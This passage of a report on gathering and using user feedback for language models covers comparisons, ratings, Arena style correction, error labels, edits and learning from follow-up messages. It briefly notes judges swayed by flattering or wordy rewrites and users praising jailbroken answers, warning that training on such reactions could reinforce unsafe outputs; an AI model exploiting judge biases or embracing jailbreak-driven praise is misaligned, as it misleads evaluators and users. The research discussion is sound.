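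People's ratings of individual responses can also conflict with their choices between the same responses. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 for individual responses and, separately, choices between pairs of them. In 500 comparisons by human annotators, the two methods produced the same result only 41% of the time. Most of the disagreements were mild, with a tie under one method and a winner under the other. The methods produced opposite winners in 14% of all comparisons, or about a third of those in which both produced a winner.

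Some of the disagreement between comparisons and ratings comes from answers that were similar in quality, where the two methods disagreed more often. The annotators also seem to have applied different standards. In one example, those who compared the answers preferred a dense response to a dull one, while those who rated the dense response marked it down for being dense and not following the instructions.

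How much a model seems to improve can depend on whether people compare its answers or rate them. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, both collected from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 candidate answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. A team that trains and tests with the same kind of feedback may therefore overestimate its progress.

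Results for LLM judges are mixed. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of writing quality in 47 languages, models scored answers considerably more accurately when they saw two side by side than when they saw one at a time. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the two methods.

Comparing two responses can also lead judges to choose based on irrelevant differences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering and asked again. The judges changed their preference about 35% of the time when comparing the answers, but only 9% of the time when scoring each one separately. In another test, the two answers followed the instructions equally well. Judges scoring them separately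 gave equal scores 85% to 93% of the time, while judges comparing them declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though they had that option.

Other studies of LLM judges show the same sensitivity. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges picked winners between answers whose average scores differed by less than half a point out of ten, and often picked the other answer when the comparison was repeated. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), adding a second of silence to each end of a recording barely changed one speech judge's scores, but when the judge compared the padded recording with the original, it chose the padded one only about 7% of the time.

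Comparisons seem better for deciding which of two versions people prefer, mainly because rising standards affect them less. They are also more sensitive to small differences, but those may be differences in tone or length. Collecting more votes reduces random noise but doesn't remove a consistent preference for the wrong thing.

### Position, length and formatting

Position bias is the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. In the battles that Arena creates from ordinary chats, voters favoured the answer on the left. Placing answers at random removes most of the effect. If a model wins 63% of its battles on the left and 57% on the right, and appears equally often on each side, its overall win rate is 60%. An LLM judge can compare each pair twice, once in each order. Bansal and colleagues did this and recorded a tie whenever the order changed the verdict. A person would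 remember the first comparison, so randomisation is the practical choice for users.

Arena found a second bias in these battles, which favored a model if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Random placement can't fix this, because companies whose models are popular in ordinary chats would benefit more often. Arena instead added a term for each bias to its regression to estimate the size of the biases and separate them from the models' scores.

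The site uses the same technique for length and formatting. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, extended the Bradley–Terry formula as follows:

P(left wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_L − β_R + γz))

z = (length_L − length_R) / (length_L + length_R)

Here z is the relative difference in length, counted in tokens, the pieces of words that models process. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The coefficient γ is the effect of length on the vote. The regression estimates γ together with the models' scores, using the variation in each model's answer length across battles. Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists.

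As a hypothetical example, suppose a wordy model's answers are 600 tokens long and a terse model's are 200, so z = 0.5, and the wordy model wins 60% of the time. If γ were 0.5, length would account for 0.25 of the wordy model's log-odds of 0.41. Without the length advantage, its win rate would be 54% and its lead would shrink from 70 points to 27.

Length affected Arena's real votes more than any other style feature. Much of the apparent strength of GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini had come from how they presented their answers. After the correction for style, both dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

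The correction covers only measured features, so a regression with terms for length and formatting doesn't adjust for a confident tone or flattery. The correction can also remove credit that a model deserves. A worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question longer and often better, and the regression can't separate the effect of the extra length on votes from the effect of the reasoning. An experiment could separate them by having people judge longer and shorter versions with the same content.

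The effects of style also depend on the task. In August 2025, Arena noticed that they differed between search and ordinary chat, and went back to the uncorrected ranking for search while it studied them. A developer who wants to correct for style should estimate the effects from votes on their own product.

Even a corrected score reflects what voters notice. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) compared Arena scores with estimates of eight skills for 13 models. It concluded that voters reward fluency, brevity and apparent confidence more than factual precision or deep reasoning, which take careful checking. Thirteen models is a small sample, and a preference for brevity is hard to reconcile with the advantage Arena found for longer answers. It is more plausible that voters undervalue qualities that take careful checking. If one answer confidently tells the tenant thirty days and the other hesitantly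 says sixty, she may well choose the confident answer even if it is wrong.

### Good enough, and by how much

A comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good enough. If both answers wrongly tell a tenant that thirty days' notice is sufficient, she will probably choose the clearer one, and the model that wrote it will gain points. The resulting scores are also relative, so adding 100 points to every model's score would leave every predicted win rate unchanged. A model that is ahead of its rivals on Arena with a score of 1,527 may still give unreliable answers.

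The "both are bad" button partly fills this gap. The average rating of the models in Arena's battles rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024, according to Chen and colleagues. A typical model from the end of that period would be expected to beat a typical one from the start 78% of the time. Yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. A designer should include this option and report its share separately, and should keep some unchanged models in the test to detect any drift in standards. Arena's votes from converted chats can't be used for this measure because they always have a winner.

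A vote does not record how strong the preference was. A 60% win rate could mean that 60% of users found the new version slightly more pleasant, or that 80% saw no real difference and chose at random while the other 20% chose the new version because the old one had given them a useless answer. The improvement matters far more to the affected users in the second case, but the Bradley–Terry score would be the same in both because it measures how consistently people prefer one model to another.

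As with thumbs, the overall figure can hide a serious fault in one topic. A version that loses every comparison on the 1% of prompts where it gives dangerous advice, but wins 55% of the rest, would still win about 54.5% overall. Buttons for "slightly better" and "much better" would capture some of the difference in severity, but only if users recognised the danger. They would also bring back the problem of rating habits, because users differ in how readily they choose "much better".

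## Comments, error labels and marked passages

From a thumbs-down or a lost comparison, a developer learns that a user disliked an answer, but not what was wrong with it. Several richer formats ask for that detail. Suppose a local tenants' group tells the tenant that she should have had sixty days' notice, and she goes back to the assistant's answer. In this invented case, it reads:

> Your landlord must give you at least thirty days' notice of a rent increase. You received forty days, so the increase is valid. Good communication between landlords and tenants can prevent many disputes. I can help you write a letter to confirm the new rent.

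The first two sentences are false and the third is filler. The answer also doesn't mention that notice rules vary from place to place.

| Format | What the tenant does | What the log stores |
|---|---|---|
| Reason list | Presses thumbs-down and picks "Factually wrong" | One category for the whole answer |
| Separate scores | Gives accuracy 1 out of 5, completeness 2, clarity 5 and tone 5 | Four numbers for the whole answer |
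| Marked passage | Highlights "thirty days" and picks "Factually wrong" | A category and the passage's start and end |
| Comment | Types "It's 60 days here, not 30" | A sentence of text |
| Correction | Rewrites the first two sentences and deletes the third | Both versions of the answer |

Only the comment and the correction record the right notice period.

### Reason lists

A developer can count reasons directly, for example by calculating the share of thumbs-down ratings marked "Factually wrong". The reliability of the count depends on the list of reasons. Google PAIR advises that the options should be mutually exclusive, cover every case and match how users judge their experience. Exclusive options suit an answer with one fault, but the tenant has several complaints, so checkboxes would serve her better. The shares would then add up to more than 100%.

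Designers can build a list from users' own words. For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had three annotators mark what they liked and disliked in 100 answers and explain why. They sorted the explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. The list has separate entries for a factual error and for "I just disagree with it", so the landlord could object to a correct answer without marking it as a factual error. But nineteen options are too many for a phone screen, and the researchers expect advice or programming to need a different list.

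A list of error labels can also follow the parts of the system. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022), people talked with chatbots that could search the internet. When a reply was poor, they chose whether the bot needed a better search query, better use of the search results or something else. Each option corresponds to a component that an engineer can repair, but users can only choose sensibly if the product lets them see its searches.

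### Separate scores

The tenant's four scores average 3.25, above the middle of the scale, even though the answer is wrong. If accuracy counted for 70% of the total and each other quality for 10%, the weighted average would be 1.9. The developer therefore has to choose the weights, preferably before seeing which version of the model scores higher under them. Another option is to keep the scores separate and require a minimum for accuracy.

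The weights also matter in training. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained separate reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, then used all three to train a model to answer questions from reference passages. When they cut the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, the answers became 46% longer. By the reward models' own estimates, the share of sentences without factual errors rose from 76% to 86%, while the share of clauses without irrelevant or repetitive material fell from 64% to 43%.

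Separate scores have two other weaknesses. A user's general impression can affect all of them, as it may have done in the mental health study. A low accuracy score also doesn't show where the error is, which matters more as answers get longer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason for collecting written comments instead for *HelpSteer3*, a feedback dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

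### Marked passages

A marked passage does locate the error. Wu and colleagues turned such marks into rewards for individual parts of an answer. Leaving out completeness, which they scored once for the whole answer, and a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behavior, the reward is

reward = Σₖ wₖ Σⱼ Rₖ(j)

where k is a type of fault, j is a segment of the answer and wₖ is the weight for that fault. Rₖ(j) is +1 if the reward model finds no fault of that type in the segment and −1 if it finds one. In their main experiment the weights were 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for facts. If the reward models judged the tenant's answer correctly, its first sentence would earn 0.3 for being relevant and lose 0.5 for being false, for a total of −0.2. The filler sentence would lose 0.3 and gain 0.5, so the model would get a small reward for a true but useless remark.

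CH-Wang and colleagues instead asked the model that had written an answer to fix one disliked passage at a time, which produced a chain of versions. They used each pair of consecutive versions for training, treating the later one as better. Their annotators disliked 4.7 passages per answer on average, so one annotated answer produced several pairs. The method relies on the model being able to fix the fault. In this experiment the model had a source document to consult, but a model told only that "thirty days" was wrong might replace it with another wrong number.

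Users can't highlight what an answer leaves out, so the missing warning about local rules would go unrecorded. Wu and colleagues got around this by asking annotators to mark the omitted information in the reference passages. Unmarked text is also ambiguous, because the reader may have approved of it or not bothered to mark it. CH-Wang's annotators marked only one liked passage for every two answers, and they seem unlikely to have disliked or been indifferent to everything else.

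### Written comments

A comment can report any fault, including an omission, and it can supply the right answer. But a person or a model has to sort comments before a developer can count them. Suppose 20 of 200 comments report a factual error. A model that recognizes 90% of these but also mislabels 10% of the other comments as factual error reports would flag 18 real reports and 18 false ones. The developer would then count factual error reports in 18% of comments instead of 10%. To catch such errors, people should label a random sample of the comments and compare their labels with the model's.

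HelpSteer3 made comments easier to sort by standardizing their opening words. Each annotator began by stating that the response was not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, then explained why in 2 to 10 sentences. Software can convert the opening into a five-point rating, and the rest of the comment gives the reasons for it.

Stranges and Yang convert a comment into a score without using categories. In their "What Is Missing" method, a judge describes what an answer lacks. A language model then represents the answer and the description as vectors, A and D, which lie in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. The answer's score is the cosine of the angle between them:

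score = (A · D) / (‖A‖ ‖D‖)

If nothing is missing, the answer gets the maximum score of 1. Otherwise, the method treats similarity as a sign that little is missing. This assumption is plausible when the description introduces a new topic, but doubtful when it corrects a factual error. "The notice period is sixty days, not thirty" is very similar in meaning to the tenant's wrong answer, so that answer would probably score well.

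Only 2% of pairs tied under this method, far fewer than with scores from 1 to 10. But random numbers would also produce few ties, so fewer ties help only if the extra distinctions are correct. After training with the new scores, a model beat its original version in 52.0% of 1,000 tests, compared with 50.1% after training with ordinary scores and 49.9% after training with random ones. The differences were not statistically significant. The judge that wrote the descriptions was a language model, and Stranges and Yang leave tests with human judges to future work.

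### Edits and corrections

People who use an assistant to draft a letter or a program often edit the result because they need it to be right. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to learn from the original and edited versions:

- Train the model to write the edited version.
- Treat the two versions as a pairwise comparison that the edited one won.
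- Count the changes and train the model to write drafts that need fewer.

The number of words changed measures how much the user edited, not how serious the fault was. Correcting the notice period from "thirty" to "sixty" changes one word, while deleting the filler sentence removes ten, so counting changed words makes the filler look ten times as bad as the false notice period.

The best method depends partly on how thoroughly people edit. Misra and colleagues trained a small model on 20,000 edited summaries and measured how much editing its new summaries needed, as a fraction of their length. Without training, the figure was 0.95. Training on the edited text lowered it to 0.54 if the editors had fixed everything they disliked, but only to 0.93 if they had fixed some faults and left others. Training on comparisons worked better with partial editors (0.83) than with thorough ones (1.08, worse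 than no training). Combining the two methods gave 0.21 for thorough editors and 0.36 for partial ones. For emails, comparisons alone did as well as the combination or better. The researchers did not test the method based on counting changes, and they used a language model to simulate all the editors. The simulated partial editors picked faults to fix at random, whereas a person would probably start with the worst.

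Edits can also reflect what is easy to change. In HelpSteer3, a separate group of annotators edited responses using other people's comments, but some ignored the comments and changed what they thought needed changing. Those edits shortened the responses by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the comments lengthened them by 33. The researchers suspect that deleting text was easier than writing it. A developer who trains on edits by hurried users could likewise end up with a model that gives shorter responses than users want.

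### Does finer feedback train better models?

Xu and colleagues collected several feedback formats from the same conversations, which makes their comparison unusually direct. They trained two chatbots on each kind of feedback and had people judge the new replies.

| Feedback used in training | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
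| Binary ratings | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the faulty part of the system | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Binary ratings and corrections to the faulty part | 47.0% | 59.1% |

More detailed feedback did not reliably help. Binary ratings beat comments for both chatbots and beat corrected replies for one of them. The largest gains came from corrections to a specific component, such as a better search query, especially when combined with ratings. The formats needed different training methods, so the differences in the table partly reflect those methods. With a simpler method, the same binary ratings produced 36.1% and 53.7% good replies. Both chatbots were also tiny by current standards, and newer models may make better use of comments.

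Marked passages did somewhat better in Wu and colleagues' experiment. On 200 test questions, they compared a model trained on marked passages with one trained on pairwise comparisons. People preferred the first model's answer 61 times and the second's 49 times, with 90 ties. That difference could easily be due to chance. The benefit was clearer for completeness, one of the qualities the annotators had been asked about. The model trained on marked passages gave the more complete answer 39 times and the less complete one 19 times.

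CH-Wang and colleagues found a larger advantage. After training on only 277 annotated answers, their model had an Elo-style score of 1634, compared with 1465 for a model trained on ordinary comparisons. That 169-point gap implies a 73% win rate, though the gap's confidence interval ran from 4 to 247 points. Having more training pairs doesn't explain the gap, because the model still scored 1620 when trained on the same number of pairs as the other methods.

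It is less clear that the marks caused the improvement, because the model also rewrote its answers and the experiment did not test rewriting without the marks. HelpSteer3 includes a test of this kind, with comments instead of marks. The researchers trained one model to edit answers using comments and another to edit them without. On a benchmark of easy questions, the model with comments scored 64.4 and the model without them scored 67.4. On a benchmark of hard questions, the model with comments scored 86.4, the model without them scored 84.5, and the unedited answers scored 85.0. The margins of error on the hard benchmark were about 1.5 points, so the advantage of comments there is only suggestive. It is plausible, though, that a model can improve answers to easy questions without help but needs comments to improve answers to hard ones.

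People also compared the full HelpSteer3 system, which generates many drafts, comments and edits, with the original model. They rated the system's answers better in 16 of 44 cases, worse in 7 and about the same in 21.

### Time, agreement and drop-out

Detailed annotation can be quick for people who are already reading carefully. CH-Wang's annotators took 455 seconds to mark and compare two answers, 9% longer than the 419 seconds they needed to compare them without marking. In Wu and colleagues' study, marking one answer took about six minutes, as did comparing four answers, while writing a full answer took about fifteen.

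These figures are weak evidence of how much effort marking passages would add for ordinary users. The annotators spent most of their time reading difficult questions and long answers, so marking added little. A user who has just read an answer can press thumbs-down in a second, whereas marking a passage might take her twenty. CH-Wang and colleagues leave open whether the people who ask the questions could mark passages.

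Agreement also falls as labels become finer. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. CH-Wang's annotators had a kappa of 0.47 when choosing the better answer, but negligible agreement on which exact passages to mark and why. Nobody had to mark every fault, and an annotator might well have accepted a colleague's marks, so the low agreement doesn't mean that they contradicted one another. Wu and colleagues also found little agreement on where an error began and ended, but reasonably high agreement on whether a sentence contained a factual error. A developer can therefore let people highlight freely and then count errors by sentence.

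High reported agreement sometimes comes from filtering. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.89 for 40,476 comparisons, each with a short written justification from every annotator. They collected three to five judgments per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded comparisons where even those three differed widely. This is a sensible way to clean training data, but the 0.89 describes only the judgments they kept, so it doesn't show how often people agree before filtering.

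The biggest obstacle is probably that many users don't give feedback. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about giving feedback to chatbots. Many said that when an answer was poor, they repeated the request, started again or fixed the result themselves. Some knew what they wanted but couldn't put it into words, and others didn't check answers closely enough to comment on them. Four of the five inexperienced users hadn't known they could give feedback. The researchers then built an interface with six feedback aids, and 20 people gave more and better feedback with it than with ChatGPT's usual interface. This is encouraging, but people in a study have agreed to make an effort, which ordinary users may not do.

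Xu and colleagues warn that asking for detail may put real users off and reduce the total amount of feedback. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) argues that users can't be expected to supply a thumb and a correction for every mistake, but often say in their own words what went wrong. Its method collects many comments, but thumbs and corrections for only a few replies. A feedback form with optional steps should at least save each answer as the user gives it, so that someone who abandons the comment box still leaves a thumb and a reason.

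### Choosing the level of detail

A developer should ask users for only as much detail as it needs to make a decision. Fewer users respond when asked for more detail, and detail that wouldn't change the decision isn't useful. For example, of the invented assistant's 2,000 weekly thumbs-down, 600 might come with a reason, 200 with a comment, 40 with a marked passage and 10 with a corrected answer.

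| Decision | Feedback to use |
|---|---|
| Do users prefer the new version? | Thumbs or pairwise comparisons |
| Which kind of fault should the team work on next? | Reason list |
| What is wrong with the tenancy answers? | Comments, then passages marked by recruited annotators |
| How should the model rewrite its drafts? | Users' edits |

The team needs as many judgments as possible to find out which version users prefer, and asking everyone for reasons would only slow the test. It needs to know which complaints are most common to choose the next fault to work on. With 600 reasons a week, it can estimate a category that makes up 20% of them to within about three percentage points, which is enough to tell a common complaint from a rare one. The team shouldn't rank faults by frequency alone, since a reply that states a false notice period does more damage than a wordy one.

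Tenancy questions make up 1% of rated conversations, so at the usual approval rate they would produce about 20 thumbs-down and two comments a week. Two comments may raise a suspicion, but they are too few to show how often the assistant gets the law wrong or which rules it confuses. The team could instead draw 100 tenancy answers at random, including ones nobody rated, and have two annotators mark each one while consulting the relevant law. At the pace of CH-Wang's annotators, that would take about 13 hours in total, plus any time spent checking the law.

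Ten corrected answers a week would come to 520 a year, while Misra and colleagues used at least 10,000 edited texts for each task. The team would do better to collect edits where users already make them. If 20,000 conversations a week produced a letter and users edited 5% of those letters inside the product, the team would have 1,000 edits a week and could reach 10,000 in ten weeks. It should not count the other letters as approved, because many users will copy the text into an email and correct it there.

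## Reading feedback from follow-up messages and behaviour

Many people who never click thumbs up or down still react to an answer in their next message. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users give ratings such as thumbs. If 400,000 of the invented assistant's one million weekly conversations continued after the first answer, the developer would have at least 400,000 follow-up messages a week, compared with 10,000 thumbs ratings, though only some of the messages would be feedback.

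### Kinds of feedback in conversation

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts conversational feedback into five types. The examples below are replies the tenant might send after reading that thirty days' notice is enough.

| Type | Example | What else it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Great, thanks" | Politeness, or relief at a wrong answer |
| Rephrasing | "I meant the notice my landlord has to give me" | Her first question was unclear |
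| Pointing out an error | "That's wrong" | She dislikes a true answer |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "It's 60 days here, not 30" | Her correction is wrong |
| Asking for clarification | "Does that apply to every kind of lease?" | The answer made her curious |

Any other message, such as a new question, counts as no feedback. However, feedback can be hard to distinguish from a new request. Liu and colleagues treat "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback because it implies that the first plot was incomplete, but the user may have thought of labels only after seeing the plot. Researchers also define the types of feedback differently. Liu and colleagues define a request for clarification as a request for information that the answer left out, while other researchers use the same term for expressions of doubt such as "Are you sure?".

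### How common it is and how well software finds it

Liu and colleagues labelled the user messages after the opening request in 109 conversations. They took 34 from WildChat, a collection of chats with GPT models that people could use for free if they shared their logs, and 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from Arena's early days. Two of the researchers labelled the same conversations and agreed with a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on its exact type.

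Feedback was common, especially late in a conversation. In the LMSYS chats, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of the 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat the figures were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86. Most of the feedback was negative, and praise was rare.

These rates probably overstate how often users are dissatisfied. The LMSYS conversations came from a set in which earlier researchers had already found feedback. A conversation is also more likely to reach a fifth message if the first four answers didn't resolve the user's problem, so late messages come disproportionately from people who were having trouble.

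GPT-4o-mini detected this feedback poorly when Liu and colleagues gave it the full conversations and a prompt with worked examples. It identified the exact type correctly for 49% of messages. When it only had to decide whether a message contained feedback, it was right 42% of the time, worse than if it had answered "yes" every time. It caught 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. If the invented assistant received 100,000 messages with feedback a week, a detector with those error rates would find 36,000 of them and flag about 23,000 others by mistake.

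GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models should be better at spotting open complaints, but unstated dissatisfaction may remain hard to recognise. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. It tested whether a model could pick out the messages that came straight after those answers, which made up 17.8% of the total. It measured average precision, roughly the share of flagged messages that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser ways of flagging. Random guessing would score 17.8%.

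GPT-5.1 scored 26% when it saw only the user's message and 20% when it also saw the assistant's previous answer. A much smaller model trained for the task scored highest, at 33%. It scored 32% when it saw only the assistant's answer and not the user's reaction. With so few conversations, differences of a few points mean little, but none of the methods came close to reliable detection.

Changes of subject caused some errors. After an explanation of how to write a search function, one user pasted in the name of another function, and GPT-5.1 misclassified this as dissatisfaction, though the user had reported none. Very short messages were also difficult. One user who had asked for an Instagram profile text replied only "SHORTER". Some methods detected such messages better when they could compare them with the user's earlier messages, because an abrupt change in style was a clue.

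Other failures leave no trace in the conversation. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) distinguishes visible failures, which the user notices and reacts to, from invisible ones, in which the answer is wrong but the user seems satisfied and may even thank the assistant. The tenant's case is invisible, so even a perfect detector would label her "Great, thanks" as praise and mislead the developer.

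### The dispute over noise

Feedback can also teach a model the wrong thing even when it is correctly labelled. In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones. Liu and colleagues read these requests and found users praising the assistant for answering ones it should have refused. Many of the praised LMSYS requests were jailbreaking attempts, in which users tried to get around the model's safety rules and used praise to keep the attempt going. The WildChat results were more encouraging in one respect, because the requests that led to praise were also the clearest and most specific.

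Liu and colleagues then tested whether negative feedback could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints, either using the complaint or starting from scratch, and trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on these answers. For comparison, they also trained on new answers to random requests, and tried a simpler method that encourages the original answers users had praised and discourages those they had criticised. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users. The table gives the results for WildChat data.

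| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Encourage praised answers, discourage criticised ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

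Showing the complaint gave the best scores on the short questions but the worst of the three new-answer methods on the long ones, where Vicuna scored below its starting point. Much of the improvement elsewhere came from learning from a stronger model. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which may make it follow detailed instructions less closely.

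Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, whose earlier work supplied the five types of feedback, argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) that the fault lies in how researchers evaluate the results. They ran two tests. In the first, a model introduced one of four kinds of error at a time into 500 good answers, for example by reversing cause and effect or leaving out a crucial step. It also wrote a short complaint about each error, including how to fix it. The second test used 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised every answer twice, once with the feedback and once without.

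An LLM judge first decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. In a separate prompt, it chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The last column of the table is limited to cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, so a good judge should choose that revision every time.

| Test | Fixed with feedback | Fixed without feedback | Judge chose the fixed revision |
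|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 96% | 86% | 55% |
| Planted errors, small model | 81% | 49% | 81% |
| Real feedback, large model | 89% | 70% | 34% |
| Real feedback, small model | 53% | 26% | 54% |

The evidence from planted errors is fairly strong. The researchers knew what was wrong with each answer, and when people checked a sample of the verdicts on whether the error was gone, kappa was 0.81. But when the large model could fix an error only with the complaint, the judge identified the better revision only about half the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback tended to change style more and content less, and they think the judge favoured the more polished revisions. They also found that a model judges worst on the problems it cannot fix by itself. Even telling the model only that something was wrong raised the share of fixed errors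 by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one.

The results on real feedback deserve much less weight. When people checked 63 of those verdicts, kappa was only 0.24. The measure also favours revisions made with feedback almost by construction, because it is based on whether a revision did what the user wanted, and only one of the two revisions was written with that information. If the landlord wrongly insisted that forty days was plenty, a revision that agreed with him would count as a fix. The rise from 70% to 89% is therefore good evidence that a model follows the feedback it is given, but weaker evidence that its answers improved. The judge's low score of 34% has the same weakness, since the doubtful verdicts determined which revision it should have chosen.

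Liu and colleagues' own results partly support the reply. They compared the new answers using a reward model. On the LMSYS data, the answer written with the complaint in view scored higher 19% of the time when the reward model was given only the original request, and 48% of the time when it was given the complaint too. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from evaluating the answers without the complaint, but 48% is still not an advantage. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, so they have not shown that the losses on WildBench weren't real, although GPT-4 did the scoring there and may have lacked the same information.

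The two studies also used different feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that would not apply to everyone with the same question. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and later say it should be vegan. This excluded 52% of the real feedback they found. It seems likely that raw feedback is too noisy to train on but that a filtered part of it is useful. For now, developers could use follow-ups to find answers worth checking. If several tenants dispute the thirty-day figure, someone can look up the law and add the checked answer to a test set or training data.

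### Learning from the next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, try to do without labels altogether. Their method relies on the fact that a language model can often improve an answer once it has read the user's reaction. It works as follows:

1. Take the conversation so far (x), the assistant's answer (y) and the user's next message (o).
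2. Compute how probable the model finds each token of the answer, given x.
3. Add o to the prompt, with a note that it is a future message that should guide the answer, and compute the probabilities of the same tokens again.
4. Compare the two, and train the model to make a token more likely if its probability rose and less likely if it fell.

The comparison for the token in position i is

Aᵢ = log P(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log P(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

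where P is the model's probability for that token, given everything after the bar. The model doesn't have to write a new answer, and nobody has to decide whether the message was a complaint.

In the researchers' example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that she said YES or NO only. Suppose, for illustration, that the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.70 to 0.84 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.60 to 0.06. With natural logarithms, "YES" scores log(0.84/0.70) ≈ 0.18 and the comma scores log(0.06/0.60) ≈ −2.3. Training would make the model slightly more likely to open with "YES" and much less likely to continue after it. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

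The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations, which yielded about 50,000 exchanges. The conversations came from a subset, about 3% of WildChat, that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. For comparison, the researchers who trained Qwen3-8B repeated the training on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations.

| Benchmark | Before | After, filtered chats | After, random chats |
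|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (mathematics and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Filtered chats produced small gains on every benchmark, but most of those gains shrank or disappeared with random chats. So the method still benefits from detecting feedback first. Results for other models were more mixed. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and code. LLM judges score AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, so the gains there could partly reflect style. Software can check the answers on IFEval and MMLU-Pro, where the improvements were about one point each.

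The gains didn't come from copying the logged answers, which older GPT models had written. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

This method handles a change of subject better than the detectors did. When a user asked for an email and then typed "What is 27*4?", the new question hardly changed the probabilities of the words in the email, so the model learned almost nothing from it. The method handles corrections less well if they depend on facts about the user. If the tenant replies "It's 60 days here, not 30" and her original question didn't say where she lived, training would make "thirty" less likely for anyone who asks the same question, including people in places where thirty is right.

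The researchers also warn that the method doesn't distinguish honest feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. If a user is delighted by a jailbroken answer, training on that reaction could reinforce that behaviour. The method may be better suited to learning one person's tastes. The vegan's complaint, which was useless for improving recipes in general, would help the model suggest recipes to that user. In a test with a simulated user who liked concise and casual answers, the trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions.

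### Copying, regenerating and leaving

Some signals contain no words. A user who copies an answer has probably found a use for it, but most satisfied users may have no reason to copy anything. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe copying as the result of two things that must both be true:

P(copy) = P(likes the answer) × P(would copy an answer she liked)

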